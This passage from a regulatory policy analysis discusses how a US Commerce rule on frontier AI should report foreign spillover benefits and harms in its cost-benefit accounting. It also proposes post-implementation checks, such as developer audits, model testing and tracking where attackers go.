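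For most frontier AI rules, a separate line seems best, because the agency can publish its estimate and a sceptical reader can exclude it. The agency should label the line as harm Americans avoid because of changes abroad, since the 2003 circular also asks agencies to report effects beyond US borders separately and readers could confuse the two. It should also give the range, because the possibility of a $15 million loss is at least as important as the central estimate.

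The agency can still rely on the spillover when it reports it on a separate line. Executive Order 12866 recognizes that some costs and benefits are hard to quantify, so Commerce could admit that the domestic benefits fall $2 million short and explain why it still considers the rule worthwhile.

A description in words alone is appropriate when no one can defend even a rough value for *a*, as may be true for the Chinese developers. It is also the most likely choice under an administration that has stopped putting a dollar value on some of the health benefits of cleaner air. It would not be unusual, since Robinson notes that many analyses of major rules lack reasonably complete estimates of costs and benefits, and that some don't quantify benefits at all. The description should still name the developers that might respond, what they might do and what could go wrong, rather than say only that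 "other countries may follow."

Whichever method it chooses, the agency must count the harm from attackers who switch models, even if it leaves out the benefits of foreign adoption. That harm falls on Americans and results from the rule's effect on American models. An agency that left out the benefits of foreign adoption would still have to subtract the $3 million in harm, which would lower the benefits to $105 million.

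### Tests after the rule takes effect

Dudley (2023), of George Washington University, suggested that OMB give agencies more guidance on designing rules that they can later evaluate and learn from. This would be particularly useful for foreign spillover, since the first estimate will be mostly guesswork. Commerce could publish its predictions with the rule and set a date for checking them.

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would be a poor test. In the example, the chance of getting through ten years without one is about 90.4 percent without the rule and 91.5 percent with it, so ten quiet years would say almost nothing about whether the rule worked. These observations would be more informative:

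- **Duties that only the US rule imposes.** If Mistral begins independent yearly audits but its EU-required testing stays the same, the US rule is a likely cause. If both improve together, European enforcement may explain the change.
- **American revenue.** If foreign companies respond in order to keep American customers, those with more American revenue should change more.
- **Tests of the models.** The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could repeat its tests of DeepSeek's models and run the same ones on the other foreign developers' models. For open-weight models, it should also check whether users can still remove the safeguards cheaply. The results would help to estimate *e*.
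- **Where attackers go.** Police reports, and companies' own reports of misuse, could show whether attackers turned to Chinese models after American ones refused to help. Data on ordinary customers would be easier to get but would say less about *o*.
- **The text of foreign laws.** Commerce could check new foreign bills for unusual details from the US rule.
- **What happens if the rule is suspended.** If a court blocked the rule and Mistral cancelled its audits, the rule had probably caused them. If Mistral kept them, it might have found them useful, or it might have wanted them all along.

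Commerce needs to start testing foreign models before the rule takes effect. Without tests from 2027, a good result in 2030 would not show that anything had improved. Some developers may also change early because they expect the rule, so a baseline measured on the day it takes effect could miss part of the response.

A single outcome cannot confirm or refute a probability, and there are only six main foreign developers to observe. If Commerce estimates a 30 percent added chance that Mistral will hire an auditor and Mistral hires one, the estimate could still have been too high. Commerce could learn more by making a separate prediction for each developer on each duty, which would give it a few dozen forecasts to score. Many of them would depend on the same events, such as a change of government in France, so they would provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts.
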